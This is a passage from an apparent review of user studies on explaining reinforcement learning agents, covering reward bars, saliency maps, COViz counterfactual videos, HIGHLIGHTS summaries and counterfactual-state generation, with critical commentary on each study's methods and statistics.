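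The predictors are also only a partial guide to the agent's choices. In a small grid world, adding the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones predicted the agent's action 72% of the time, and at least 83% of the time where the influences were strong. With 15 predictors in the survival game Crafter, this method predicted the action 73% of the time, although the combined influences came within about 3% of the agent's own estimates of future reward. When two actions have nearly the same value, a small error can change which one looks best.

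In the first user study, 81 people predicted whether an agent in a grid world would go up or down around some coloured shapes, one of which was dangerous. The researchers arranged for everyone's first prediction to be wrong. Participants then saw an explanation and made two more predictions in new layouts.

| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 85.7% |
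| Average Q-value of each route | 66.7% |
| Heat map of the value of each position | 63.2% |
| Correct answer only | 55.0% |

Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was significant. The sentences presumably helped because they named the dangerous shape, which people needed to know about in the next layout. People had to work out which shape was dangerous for themselves from the Q-values and the heat map.

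The second study used the game Crafter and had 96 participants. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that nobody could rely on experience of similar games. Correct predictions rose from 40.6% to 71.9% after an experiential explanation, stayed at 28.1% for people who saw the agent's values, and fell from 37.5% to 34.4% for those who saw no explanation. The improvement is large and significant, but the experiential explanations also listed what the agent would prioritize next, which is close to what participants had to predict. This objection applies more strongly to the task of ranking the influences on a decision, because the explanation had already listed the main ones.

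### Telling people what a robot has misunderstood

People may also need an explanation to correct an agent. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested this with a real robot arm learning to carry a mug of coffee across a table. It had to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and people. The robot learned from human demonstrations how much each of these four features mattered, but the first demonstrations underemphasized one of them.

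Twelve people then guided the arm by hand to give corrective demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked to be shown the movement. In another, it first replayed how it would currently move the mug. In the third, it said which feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two misunderstood features in every condition.

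| Before the demonstration | Average change in the quality of the learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Replay of behaviour | −0.016 |
| Sentence naming the feature | +0.021 |

The scale runs from the worst available movement (0) to the best (1), so the changes are small. The sentence was still significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), while the replay was no better than no guidance. After the replay, people often misidentified the feature the robot had misunderstood. They had to work out the fault from the arm's movement, and a movement that passes near a laptop may also tilt the mug or lift it too high.

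Most of the gain came from how the robot used the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues model a person as more likely to demonstrate a movement τ if it does well on the features they are attending to:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

Here φ_i(τ) is how the movement scores on feature i, θ_i is how much that feature matters, and β_i is how much attention the person pays to it. When the robot has named the laptop, the learning program can assume a high β for the laptop and a low one for the other features in the new demonstrations. Without this adjustment, the demonstrations that followed the sentence changed the result by −0.017, no better than the others. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. In practice, the robot couldn't apply it after a replay or no guidance, because it has no information about what the person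 was attending to. The sentence was thus useful mainly because it identified the subject of the demonstration for both the person and the robot.

The sentence was also ambiguous. Told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people kept the mug as far away as possible, while others moved it closer to show a safe working distance. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. Participants didn't find the task significantly less demanding with the sentence. Five preferred the sentence, five the replay and two no guidance. Some of those who liked the replay said it gave them a concrete movement to fix.

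The sentence always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen which feature the first demonstrations would neglect. A robot that had to find the feature itself would sometimes be wrong, and would then direct people's attention to a feature it had already learned.

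## Saliency maps together with reward bars

Most of the experiments so far compared one kind of explanation with another. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes a study in which some people saw saliency maps and reward bars together. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same study in more detail.

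### The game and the four groups

The researchers built a small strategy game in which the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into quarters. At each decision it must attack an object in one of the quarters, such as a fort, a city or another tank. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies suffer damage. Its first attack in the study earned 21 points for damaging a target and 100 for destroying it. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. A large fort is worth more points than a small one but does more damage, so attacking it may leave the tank with less time to score.

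The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course, though 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers divided them into four groups of about 30, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither.

All participants worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they looked at the game map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and gave a reason. They saw the agent's move and their group's explanation of it only after answering, so a correct prediction depended on what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they described in writing how the agent worked.

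### A map for every bar

The agent had six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and the destruction of friendly ones, and a separate neural network estimated the Q-value for each type. Anderson and colleagues could therefore compute saliency maps for each bar. They changed one property of one object u, ran the network for reward type c again, and measured how far the bar for action a moved:

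Δ_u = |Q_c(s′_u, a) − Q_c(s, a)|

Here s is the actual state and s′_u is the state after the change. The program removes a tank, switches an object between enemy and ally, swaps a large object for a small one, or swaps a city for a fort. It also raises and lowers the object's health by 30% and keeps the larger of the two effects. Each kind of change has its own map, on which the object's brightness depends on Δ_u. Most of the altered states could occur in the game, which is an advantage over blurring or covering pixels.

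Suppose the bar for destroying an enemy fort is at 60. If the fort belonged to an ally, the bar would fall to 5, so the fort scores 55 on the ownership map. If one change to the fort's health moves the bar to 70 and another moves it to 52, the fort scores 10 on the health map, the larger of the two differences. Neither score shows whether the change made the bar taller or shorter.

The program then divides each score by the largest score for the same reward type and property in 16,855 games. If those maximums were 80 for ownership and 20 for health, the fort's brightness would be 0.69 on the ownership map and 0.50 on the health map. The two maps would look similar even though ownership moved the bar more than five times as far. The colours therefore show whether a property matters more than usual, but are a poor guide to which property matters most.

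Each decision had four possible attacks, with six bars per attack and five maps per bar, for a total of 24 bars and 120 maps. People who saw both maps and bars had four rows of maps to look through, while people who saw only maps had one row, for the action the agent chose.

Researchers can also make such maps with gradients. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows two maps for an agent that played Seaquest, each for a different part of the reward. One was brightest where the submarine refills its oxygen, and the other around sharks and the places where they tend to appear. A single map of the total Q-value would have mixed the two.

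### Describing how the agent works

Anderson and colleagues scored the written descriptions out of 100, with small bonuses and deductions. Participants earned 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximizes its score, it attacks enemies and not allies, and it prefers large, healthy targets.

People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points. When the researchers combined the groups, people who saw bars scored higher than people who did not (p = 0.012). The advantage for people who saw maps was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

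Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both saliency maps and reward bars to do significantly better than the group with no explanation. But neither paper reports a direct test of both explanations against bars alone, so the maps may have added little. The group with both also had more detailed maps than the group with maps alone, which may explain some of its advantage. Amitai and colleagues later made the direct comparison for a different pair of explanations, reward bars and counterfactual outcomes.

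The groups also differed in background, with engineering students making up 66% of the group that saw both explanations but 39% of the group that saw none. Engineers scored somewhat higher in the group with none (a correlation of 0.25), but not in the group with both (−0.10). Experience with strategy games mattered more, correlating with better descriptions among people who saw no explanation (0.44) or only maps (0.31), but not among people who saw bars. Newcomers may have learned from the bars something that experienced players already suspected.

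### What maps and bars each contributed

The researchers sorted the ideas in the descriptions into 18 categories and discuss four in which the groups differed. About half of all participants saw bars and about half saw maps, so it is possible to estimate how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in the same direction:

| What people noticed | People who mentioned it | How many had seen the explanation | Probability by chance |
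|---|---|---|---|
| The agent maximizes its score | 46 | 36 had seen bars | Under 0.1% |
| It considers future rewards | 13 | 9 had seen bars | 13% |
| It has an exaggerated fear of harming allies | 8 | 8 had seen bars | 0.4% |
| It behaves differently when close to death | 15 | 10 had seen maps | 15% |

The evidence is strongest for the first idea, but people could almost read that idea off the reward bars, which show the agent's predicted points for each attack. The idea was also worth 25 points in the scoring, so the difference in how often people mentioned it would by itself raise the average score of people with bars by about 10 points.

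The exaggerated fear is a more interesting case because it is a real flaw in the agent's estimates. The agent almost never attacked an ally, yet its bars often showed large expected losses from harming allies, even for attacks on enemies. The cause was the training method, SARSA, which moves each component towards

R_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. During training, the agent sometimes chose actions at random to explore the game, and some of these attacks hit allies. The bars still included those losses after training, when the random attacks had stopped.

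The highest-scoring description came from a participant who saw both explanations and worked out that the agent sometimes assigned a positive value to its own destruction, because living longer gave it more chances to harm allies. The participant spotted this flaw because the bars' predictions didn't match what happened, and nobody without the bars noticed it.

The evidence for the maps' contribution is much weaker. The agent tended to make what the researchers called "suicide" attacks when its health was low, and 10 of the 15 people who noticed this had seen maps. A split like that would be common even if the maps had made no difference. The researchers also chose these four categories from 18 after seeing the results, which makes chance a more likely explanation for the difference in any one category.

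### Predicting the next attack

Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Each group did best on some decisions, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. Guessing among the four quarters would be right 25% of the time.

| Decisions | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of people without explanations were right |
| 4 and 7 | The two groups with bars did best, but no group did better than guessing |
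| 6, 9 and 11 | People without explanations did best and people with both did worst |
| 10 and 12 | People with both did best, but no group did better than guessing |

In decisions 4 and 7, the agent ignored an enemy tank and chose another target. Many participants expected it to attack the tank because the tank was weak or threatened an ally. Only 19 people predicted decision 4 correctly, and 13 of them had seen reward bars. A likely reason is that none of the six reward types covered enemy tanks, so the agent gained little by destroying one.

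In decision 10, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted the wrong target. If 30 people had guessed at random, they would all be wrong less than once in 5,000 times, so these participants were evidently following reasoning that led them to the wrong target. One of them chose the large fort with the least health. A participant with both explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would also consider its own tank's health and would choose a target that offered enough points without too great a loss.

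Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. The example is consistent with this, but it is only one decision, and even the group with both maps and reward bars did no better than guessing. The 2019 paper calls the tank's health "key" to this decision, while the 2020 paper says only that it might have been key.

The opposite happened in decisions 6, 9 and 11, which the researchers attribute to information overload. In decision 6, a participant without explanations correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the least health. A participant with both saliency maps and reward bars tried to combine the tank's own health, the difference between allies and enemies, and a preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong quarter.

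Overload may not be the only cause. According to the researchers' scoring rules, the agent generally prefers healthier enemies, so the participant who got decision 6 wrong had described its usual behavior more accurately. The other participant was right because decision 6 was an exception. If decisions 9 and 11 were also exceptions, people with both explanations may have done badly on them because they had learned the usual pattern.

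*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, a later summary by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues of their work, reports that bars helped prediction more than maps did, although every group was inconsistent. The 2020 paper, however, says it remains unclear whether bars helped people predict at all.

### The cost of seeing both

Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 minutes for each later one. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined, which is more than five times as often per person.

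To judge whether the combination was especially slow, the researchers estimated how long people would take with both explanations. They started with the time of the group that had neither, then added the extra time people spent with maps alone and with bars alone. People with both explanations took longer than this estimate at every decision. They also reported feeling more rushed than the same calculation would predict (p = 0.015). But the time estimate includes only one row of maps, and this group had four. In the 2020 paper, the researchers therefore treat it as a minimum, and the study can't separate the effect of combining two explanations from the effect of reading more maps.

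Reward bars were demanding even without saliency maps. Participants who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007).

The reasons people gave for their predictions suggest that few combined the maps with the bars. Many people predicted the agent's move by imagining what its next explanation would look like. People with bars alone did this about 3.5 times each over the 14 decisions, people with both 3.3 times, and people with maps alone only once. In the group with both, 91% of these imagined explanations involved only bars, and just two people imagined maps and bars together. But the researchers may have missed some use of the maps, because someone who mentioned a fort's size or health could have learned from a map that it mattered or simply seen it in the game.

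People who saw only the reward bars also referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group. They may have focused so much on the bars that they neglected the game itself, which could be another reason they failed in decision 10.

### Maps and trajectories in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have little time to study several displays, so overload would matter more to them than to students playing a game. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) proposes reading an agent's trajectory, reward decomposition and saliency maps together. The agent steers one simulated aircraft across a 40-by-40-nautical-mile square and around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, it turns five degrees left or right, or flies straight.

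The saliency map is a bar chart of the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each of six inputs, including the aircraft's position, its heading and the centre of the zone. Mehmeti and colleagues compare it with the trajectory of one sample flight. The zone's coordinates scored highest between steps 150 and 200, when the aircraft flew close to the zone. After that, the distance to the target scored highest. They conclude that the agent shifts its priority from safety to reaching its goal.

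The trajectory helps because it shows where the aircraft was when the scores changed. But in this set-up the no-fly zone is always in the middle of the square. A gradient estimates how the agent's output would change if the zone moved slightly, which the agent never experienced. A high score for the zone's coordinates is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned to use the zone's position. A better test would move the zone and check whether the aircraft still avoids it.

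The results do not include the reward decomposition, which the introduction describes as a planned addition and the conclusion lists as part of the analysis. The paper lists the rewards used in training, such as a penalty of 200 for entering the zone, but the network produces only one total Q-value per action, so there are no reward bars to compare with the saliency map. No controllers tested the system.

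In *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, Hamm (2026) tested three kinds of explanation on 26 people who work in or study the field. One kind was saliency maps, which showed which aircraft influenced an agent's decision. Their understanding was 19% to 61% better, depending on the task. None of the explanations included reward bars.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested heat maps with 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The heat maps marked safe and unsafe changes of course that a search algorithm had tried, so they were neither saliency maps nor explanations of a reinforcement learning agent. Brain recordings showed lower mental workload with the heat maps, and participants were slightly more willing to use the system (p = 0.048). In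 interviews, however, the experts preferred the version that showed only the proposed solution and worried that heat maps would clutter the screen and hide critical information.

### Explanation on demand

Anderson and colleagues recommend letting users choose when to see an explanation and which kind. Users could then skip explanations in easy cases such as decision 5, where the agent had only one enemy to attack, and open a saliency map when the reward bars don't explain a decision well enough. The study didn't test this, because everyone saw the same displays throughout.

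Controllers seem to want something similar. Participants in the heat map study thought explanations would be most useful on request, when the workload was high or the situation complex. For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers about an imaginary system that proposes how to keep aircraft apart. All eight wanted an explanation when they had to write a report, and six wanted one when the system treated two similar conflicts differently. They were less interested when they agreed with the system's advice.

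That preference saves time, but it is risky when the person and the system make the same mistake, because the person then has no reason to look again. People can also be wrong without feeling they need help. The participant who picked the weakest large fort in decision 10 had a clear reason for the choice and might not have asked for a saliency map.

Users also have to know which explanation would answer their question. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to match a user's plain-language question to an explanation type, such as the importance of each input, the expected outcome or a counterfactual. Users then don't have to choose between displays, but they still have to think of the question.

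Dodge and colleagues instead gave people a procedure to follow. At regular points in a game, the user predicts what the agent should do, watches what it does, uses the explanation to work out why, and writes down what they have learned. In an experiment with experienced strategy game players, people who followed the procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations without it (p < 0.0001). They also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and more of their reports were correct. The agent planned ahead, and its explanations were diagrams of the moves it had considered, so the procedure might help less with saliency maps and reward bars.

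## Counterfactual outcomes together with reward bars

Reward bars show how much reward an agent expects from an action, but not what the agent would do to earn it. Amitai and colleagues paired them with COViz, which shows a video of the few seconds after the agent's own choice and after another action.

### How COViz produces two paths

COViz is based on a method for comparing two agents. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, let one agent act and checked at every step what the other would have done. Wherever the two differed, the second agent took over for a few steps, and the program recorded both paths. COViz needs only one agent, which it forces off its own policy for a single step:

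1. Run the agent in the simulator and rank its actions by Q-value in each state.
2. Save the state and force the second-best action.
3. Return control to the policy and record the path until it contains seven states. The forced action leads to the first of these, and the policy leads to the other six.
4. Restore the saved state, take the best action, and repeat the procedure in the next state.
5. Pair each alternative path with the seven states that actually followed.

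In the video, a red rectangle starts around the agent's green car and moves away as the paths separate. The paths might not have time to diverge in fewer than seven steps, but with many more, the difference would depend increasingly on later decisions rather than the one the user wants explained.

Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because they consider it the most likely alternative and often the most informative contrast for non-experts. COViz could also use the worst action or one the user picks, but the studies didn't test these options. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* describes choosing the second-best action as heuristic and notes that COViz works only with a fixed list of actions.

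The method also needs a simulator that can return to a saved state. An 80-step run requires 560 extra simulated steps, and the researchers made 200 runs for each agent. They only had to do this once, before showing anything to users.

### Ranking states by where the paths end

The runs produce thousands of pairs of paths, far more than anyone could watch. To choose a few, COViz scores each state sᵢ by the difference in value between the last states of its two paths:

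I(sᵢ) = |V(s^p_{i+7}) − V(s^q_{i+7})|

Here p is the agent's own path and q is the alternative. V is the value of a state, which for this kind of agent is the highest Q-value available there.

Amitai and colleagues describe the score as the estimated loss from taking the alternative action, but it leaves out any reward gained or lost along the way. If the Q-values are accurate and both paths are typical, the full loss is

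Q(sᵢ, a_p) − Q(sᵢ, a_q) = D + γ⁷ · [V(s^p_{i+7}) − V(s^q_{i+7})]

where a_p and a_q are the two actions and D is the difference in discounted reward over the seven steps. With γ at 0.9, γ⁷ is about 0.48. The table shows two made-up states with the same loss of 6:

| State | Q-values of the two actions | D | Values of the last states | COViz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a slower vehicle, with a gap on the right that stays open | 71 and 65 | 5.5 | 73 and 72 | 1 |
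| In the right-most lane, with a lorry some way ahead | 71 and 65 | 0.3 | 73 and 61 | 12 |

In the first state, the alternative is to accelerate. The car does so once, then moves right a step late, so it loses some of the reward for being in the right-most lane but ends up in almost as good a position. In the second state, accelerating brings the car close behind the lorry. The car earns about the same reward over the seven steps, but it will soon have to slow down or leave the lane.

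A ranking by Q-values would treat these states as equally important, while COViz ranks the second much higher. This makes sense for a video, because viewers can see a difference that lasts. But it could also hide good examples of an agent's preferences. For example, an agent rewarded for changing lanes collects that reward when it changes lanes. If it is forced to wait one step first, the two paths may end in equally good states and score close to zero.

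### When the agent corrects the forced action

Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing states by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. In those states the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path after the forced action, so the two videos were almost identical. Amitai and Amir had noticed a similar problem when comparing two agents. One agent might overtake a vehicle on the left and the other on the right, and each would rate the other's choice as poor, but both would reach the same position a few steps later. This is why the researchers began comparing where the paths ended.

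Ranking by the last states keeps most of these cases out of a summary, but it doesn't help a user who asks about one of them. The user would see two similar videos and could reasonably conclude that the choice made little difference to what followed. They wouldn't know why the agent preferred its own action, although reward bars for both actions might show this.

How often this happens depends on the environment. A car can usually return to its lane, but some mistakes in other environments are permanent. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of one, which would make the paths differ more but would also make the alternative less like anything the agent would do by itself.

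### Two studies of preference identification

Both studies used three motorway agents. The first two, described at the start, earned most for driving in the right-most lane and for high speed, respectively. The third earned a reward of 8 for changing lanes, 5 for driving in the right-most lane and 1 for high speed. Participants looked at four scenarios for each agent and then answered questions such as whether it prioritised high speed over changing lanes. They could go back to the explanations while answering.

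In the first study, each person saw only one type of explanation. The researchers recruited 147 people online and analysed the answers of 115, in four groups of 27 to 31. One group saw clips of the agent without any local explanation. In the second study, 49 people saw all three explanations, each with a different agent. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
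|---|---|---|
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Clips only | 0.31 | – |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either explanation alone (p < 0.001). The differences between reward bars and COViz could be due to chance (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064).

The paper also reports a significant improvement over clips only (U = 607, p = 0.002), apparently for the combination. But with 27 people in each of those groups, a U of 607 would give a p-value far below 0.001. The figures fit a comparison between reward bars and clips much better. Either way, the combination clearly did better than clips, since it scored more than twice as high.

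In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them. The first study didn't have this problem and its results were nearly the same, so practice probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

Some of the improvement with the combined explanation may come from its extra reward bars and not from the video. People who saw reward bars alone got bars only for the agent's chosen action, while people who saw the combination also got bars for the alternative. They could therefore compare the rewards the agent expected from each action, which is a main purpose of reward decomposition. A group that saw both sets of bars without a video would have shown how much the extra bars contributed.

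The results also come from few scenarios. Everyone who judged a particular agent saw the same four, so the main comparison in the first study covers 115 people but only 12 scenarios, all on one kind of road.

### What guessing would achieve

Amitai and colleagues write that reward bars and COViz each led to better-than-random performance. That would be wrong if participants had chosen between two answers, because guessing would have scored 0.50 and participants scored less than that with each explanation.

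The main text of the paper doesn't give the number of answer options. According to an earlier report of the work, *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent between the two rewards. The survey for the related Pac-Man experiment by Septon and colleagues likewise offered "cares about both the same" as a third answer. The COViz questions therefore almost certainly had three options, so guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

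If each person answered one question for each of the three pairs of rewards, and the answers were independent, a group that guessed in the first study would usually average between 0.27 and 0.39. The average scores with reward bars and with COViz were above that range, and the average with clips alone was within it. In the second study, which has fewer answers per explanation, the range would be about 0.26 to 0.41. The average with reward bars was again above the range, but the average with COViz was not.

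One third may be too low a baseline for guessing. None of the three agents valued two rewards equally, so "indifferent" was never correct, and a participant who never chose it and otherwise guessed would be right half the time. Only the combination of COViz and reward bars clearly beat that score. The claim that each explanation works by itself is therefore plausible for reward bars and doubtful for COViz, though participants in the first study did better with either one than with clips alone.

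### An agent with two related preferences

In the first study, the combination brought its largest improvement with an agent that Amitai and colleagues call tricky. They label it Agent 1 and describe it as valuing lane changes most and the right-most lane second, but in their list of rewards those preferences belong to Agent 3. The same difficulty applies to both agents, because a car has to change lanes to reach the right-most lane.

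A viewer who sees such a car move right can't tell which reward led to the move. The car's next moves are more informative. A car rewarded mainly for being in the right-most lane will usually stay there, while one rewarded mainly for changing lanes will leave again when it can. The two paths in a COViz video give the viewer more chances to see this difference.

Reward bars can also be misleading here, because a bar's height depends on how often the agent expects to earn a reward as well as how large the reward is. Suppose traffic allows the agent to change lanes three times in the next ten steps, and it spends six of those steps in the right-most lane. Ignoring discounting, it would earn 3 × 8 = 24 for changing lanes and 6 × 5 = 30 for being in the right-most lane. The bar for the right-most lane would be taller, even though the reward for a single lane change is larger. Someone who also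 saw the car repeatedly leave the right-most lane might realize that a taller bar doesn't necessarily mean a larger reward.

Amitai and colleagues don't test this interpretation, but it fits their results. One participant wrote that the two explanations were helpful together but confusing separately.

### Better answers, lower preference

After the second study, participants ranked the three explanations. Of the 49 participants, 28 (57%) ranked COViz first and 26 (53%) ranked the combination last, although the combination had led to the most correct answers. One participant called it "too confusing for me", and Amitai and colleagues suspect that many found it mentally demanding.

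The ratings that people gave after each task show no such dislike:

| Explanation | Satisfaction out of 7, first study | Satisfaction out of 7, second study | Confidence out of 5, first study | Confidence out of 5, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COViz and reward bars | 5.29 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| Reward bars | 5.06 | 5.06 | 3.80 | 4.02 |
| COViz | 4.90 | 5.16 | 4.04 | 3.93 |
| Clips only | 5.40 | – | – | – |

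None of the differences were significant, but the group that saw only clips had the highest average satisfaction and answered correctly no more often than chance. A developer who chose between these displays by asking users which they liked could easily pick the least useful one.

The rankings matter because real users can close a display they find tiring, whereas participants were paid to finish the survey and earned a small bonus for correct answers. Like Anderson and colleagues, Amitai and colleagues suggest letting users control how much they see.

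### Reward bars in selected states

Septon and colleagues had earlier tested whether reward bars work better in states that HIGHLIGHTS selects. Two of their four groups saw states that HIGHLIGHTS chose, and the other two saw states sampled at random from the agent's play, so common situations appeared most often. One group in each pair also saw reward bars.

People without bars watched short clips centred on the selected states. People with bars saw a still picture of each state, because the bars change from one state to the next and take time to read. The motorway analysis included 127 people, who saw eight scenarios for each of four agents. Three agents had the same rewards as those in the COViz studies, and the fourth was rewarded only for being in the right-most lane. The Pac-Man analysis included 159 people, who saw five scenarios for each of three agents.

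Reward bars helped people identify preferences in both experiments. On the motorway, both groups with bars did significantly better than both groups without them (p-values from 0.014 to 0.018). In Pac-Man, the same four comparisons all gave p < 0.001. People with bars did better even though their still pictures showed less of the agent's behaviour than the clips did.

The Pac-Man task gave the reward bars an advantage, however, because the researchers determined the correct answers partly from the Q-values that the bars display. They couldn't use the reward values, because an agent with ordinary rewards concentrates on normal pills, which are worth the least individually but are plentiful. Instead, they judged what each agent preferred by watching its actions and Q-values over several games. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have particularly suited reward decomposition.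 The motorway task was a fairer test because its correct answers came from the reward values.

The choice of states mattered less. HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than random clips in Pac-Man (p = 0.002), but not significantly so on the motorway. Once people had reward bars, HIGHLIGHTS made no significant overall difference in either experiment. Septon and colleagues argue that it still helped when an agent's preferences were close together, and give two examples:

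| States and display | Fast motorway agent: speed (8) or lane changes (5) | Pac-Man agent that slightly prefers blue ghosts to normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS, bars | 55% | 31% |
| Random, bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random, clips | 18% | 12% |

These examples are weak evidence. On the motorway, the 95% intervals for the two groups with bars overlap considerably (41% to 69% and 34% to 54%). In Pac-Man, even the best group did no better than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Septon and colleagues also picked out these agents after finding no overall difference.

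They recommend that future work show local explanations on still images, because people struggled with saliency maps in videos. Their experiments didn't compare reward bars beside a still image with reward bars beside a video. The later success of COViz with reward bars suggests that a video can work well if the bars don't move.

### Which states to explain

The effect of choosing better states seems to depend on the type of explanation. A short clip of an ordinary moment may show only a car driving straight ahead, but a reward bar for the same moment may still show what the agent values, because it adds up the agent's expected reward far into the future.

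A repeat of the main COViz study, with states sampled by how often the agent encountered them, partly supports this idea. In informative states, reward bars, COViz and the combination were all useful, with no significant difference between them. In less informative states, only the combination did better than what Amitai and colleagues call a coin toss. If that means 50%, reward bars alone and COViz alone also scored below it in the main study. The combination may therefore be most useful when nobody has selected an informative state beforehand, as is usual when a user asks about a decision they have just seen.

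The best selection rule also depends on what the user wants to know. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) found that people chose the better of two Pac-Man agents significantly more often after watching clips its algorithm selected than after watching random clips or clips from the start of play.

Their rule can fail when both agents are competent, because good agents often act alike in the states where mistakes matter most. Amitai and Amir tested this with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. People picked the better agent significantly more often from clips of the agents' disagreements than from separate HIGHLIGHTS clips. One HIGHLIGHTS clip showed the strongest agent jumping back and forth between logs, which several people took as a sign of indecision.

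In a motorway experiment with 45 people, the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the right-most lane, although it had been trained to keep its distance from other cars. Many people misjudged its priorities. The disagreement clips also misrepresented an agent, one that was meant to keep its distance from the car in front. There were no cars in its lane in the selected clips, so it drove fast and seemed less careful than it was. A few unrepresentative scenes can mislead people under either selection method, and with only four scenarios per agent in the COViz studies, their effect is unlikely to average out.

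None of these rules accounts for what the user already believes. A paper on Bayesian policy summaries in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) makes this criticism of HIGHLIGHTS and proposes estimating the user's beliefs about the agent's rewards when choosing what to show. Someone who already thinks that a car is rewarded for driving in the right-most lane learns little from another clip of it moving right, and would learn more from seeing it leave that lane on an empty road.

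## Adding saliency maps or action graphs to counterfactual explanations

Reward bars improved COViz because a video of two futures doesn't show what reward the agent expected from each. Adding a saliency map or an action graph to a counterfactual explanation might also help, depending on what people still get wrong when they see the counterfactual alone. Four user studies give some idea of those mistakes.

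### What people managed with counterfactuals alone

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The faulty agent couldn't see its own ship because the researchers had masked that part of its input. Participants watched both agents play a full game and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 screenshots, each beside a second picture in which the agent would act differently, with the differences highlighted. For half the participants, the second picture was a counterfactual state drawn by the generative network, and for the other half it was the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently.

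With the generated states, the number of people who picked the faulty agent rose from 17 to 27 out of 30, and 18 correctly named the ship as the problem, which nobody had done before. With the recorded frames, the number fell from 19 to 14, and only five people named the ship. Those frames came from real play, but many differed from the screenshot in so many ways that people couldn't tell which difference mattered. Olson and colleagues conclude that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation". The fall from 19 to 14 could be chance (p = 0.14), but the final gap between the groups, 27 against 14, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

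The ship stood out because it never moved in any of the faulty agent's generated states. *GANterfactual-RL* later reports that these two agents took the intended action only 17% to 18% of the time when given states generated by the same method. Participants therefore probably found the fault with pictures that were mostly not true counterfactuals. They only had to notice an object that stayed the same. The 17% to 18% figure may be too low, however, because the agents expect four successive frames and the researchers gave them the same frame four times, which removes all movement.

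*GANterfactual-RL* treats generating counterfactual states as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. It groups states by the action the agent chooses in them and trains a network to move a picture from one group to another. The agents took the intended action in 46% to 70% of the resulting states. In the user study, 81 people looked at five scenes for each of three Pac-Man agents and picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. They scored 0.80 out of 3 without explanations, 1.18 with the older counterfactual states and 1.65 with the new ones. The new states were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.001). The researchers tested only whether the older states were worse than no explanation (p = 0.953), so a test for improvement would have come close to significance.

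The same participants then chose which agent should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Counterfactual states made no significant difference. The agent trained to avoid ghosts survived about nine times as long as the agent trained on the normal score, but earned less than half as many points. The researchers suggest that participants didn't know Pac-Man well enough to judge this, since people often assume that a longer game brings more points. A counterfactual state can show that an agent turns away from a ghost, but not how this affects its score over a whole game.

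Participants were also less satisfied with the new counterfactual states than the paper's conclusions suggest. The researchers tested only whether these states raised satisfaction compared with no explanations, and the p-value of 0.996 implies that they lowered it.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, look for counterfactual states that the agent could actually reach. From the current state s, they search for a sequence of actions A that leads to a state in which the agent would take the action the user asked about, a′. They choose the sequence that minimizes

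L(s, A, a′) = αR + βF + γS

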